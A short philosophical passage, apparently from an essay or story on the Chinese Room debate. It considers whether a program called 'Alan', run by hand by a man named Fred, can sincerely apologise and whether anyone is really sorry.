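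"Alan" later writes to say he is sorry. He claims that he is a real mind running on Fred's brain, that he sincerely believed he was on a supercomputer, and that he doesn't find Fred's joke funny. Searle's answer was that Alan does not exist. Almond suspected that even people who believe the right program is enough for a mind would not stay friends with Alan. Whether they should depends on whether someone other than Fred is sorry, and Elizabeth could not find that out by choosing a definition of intelligence.
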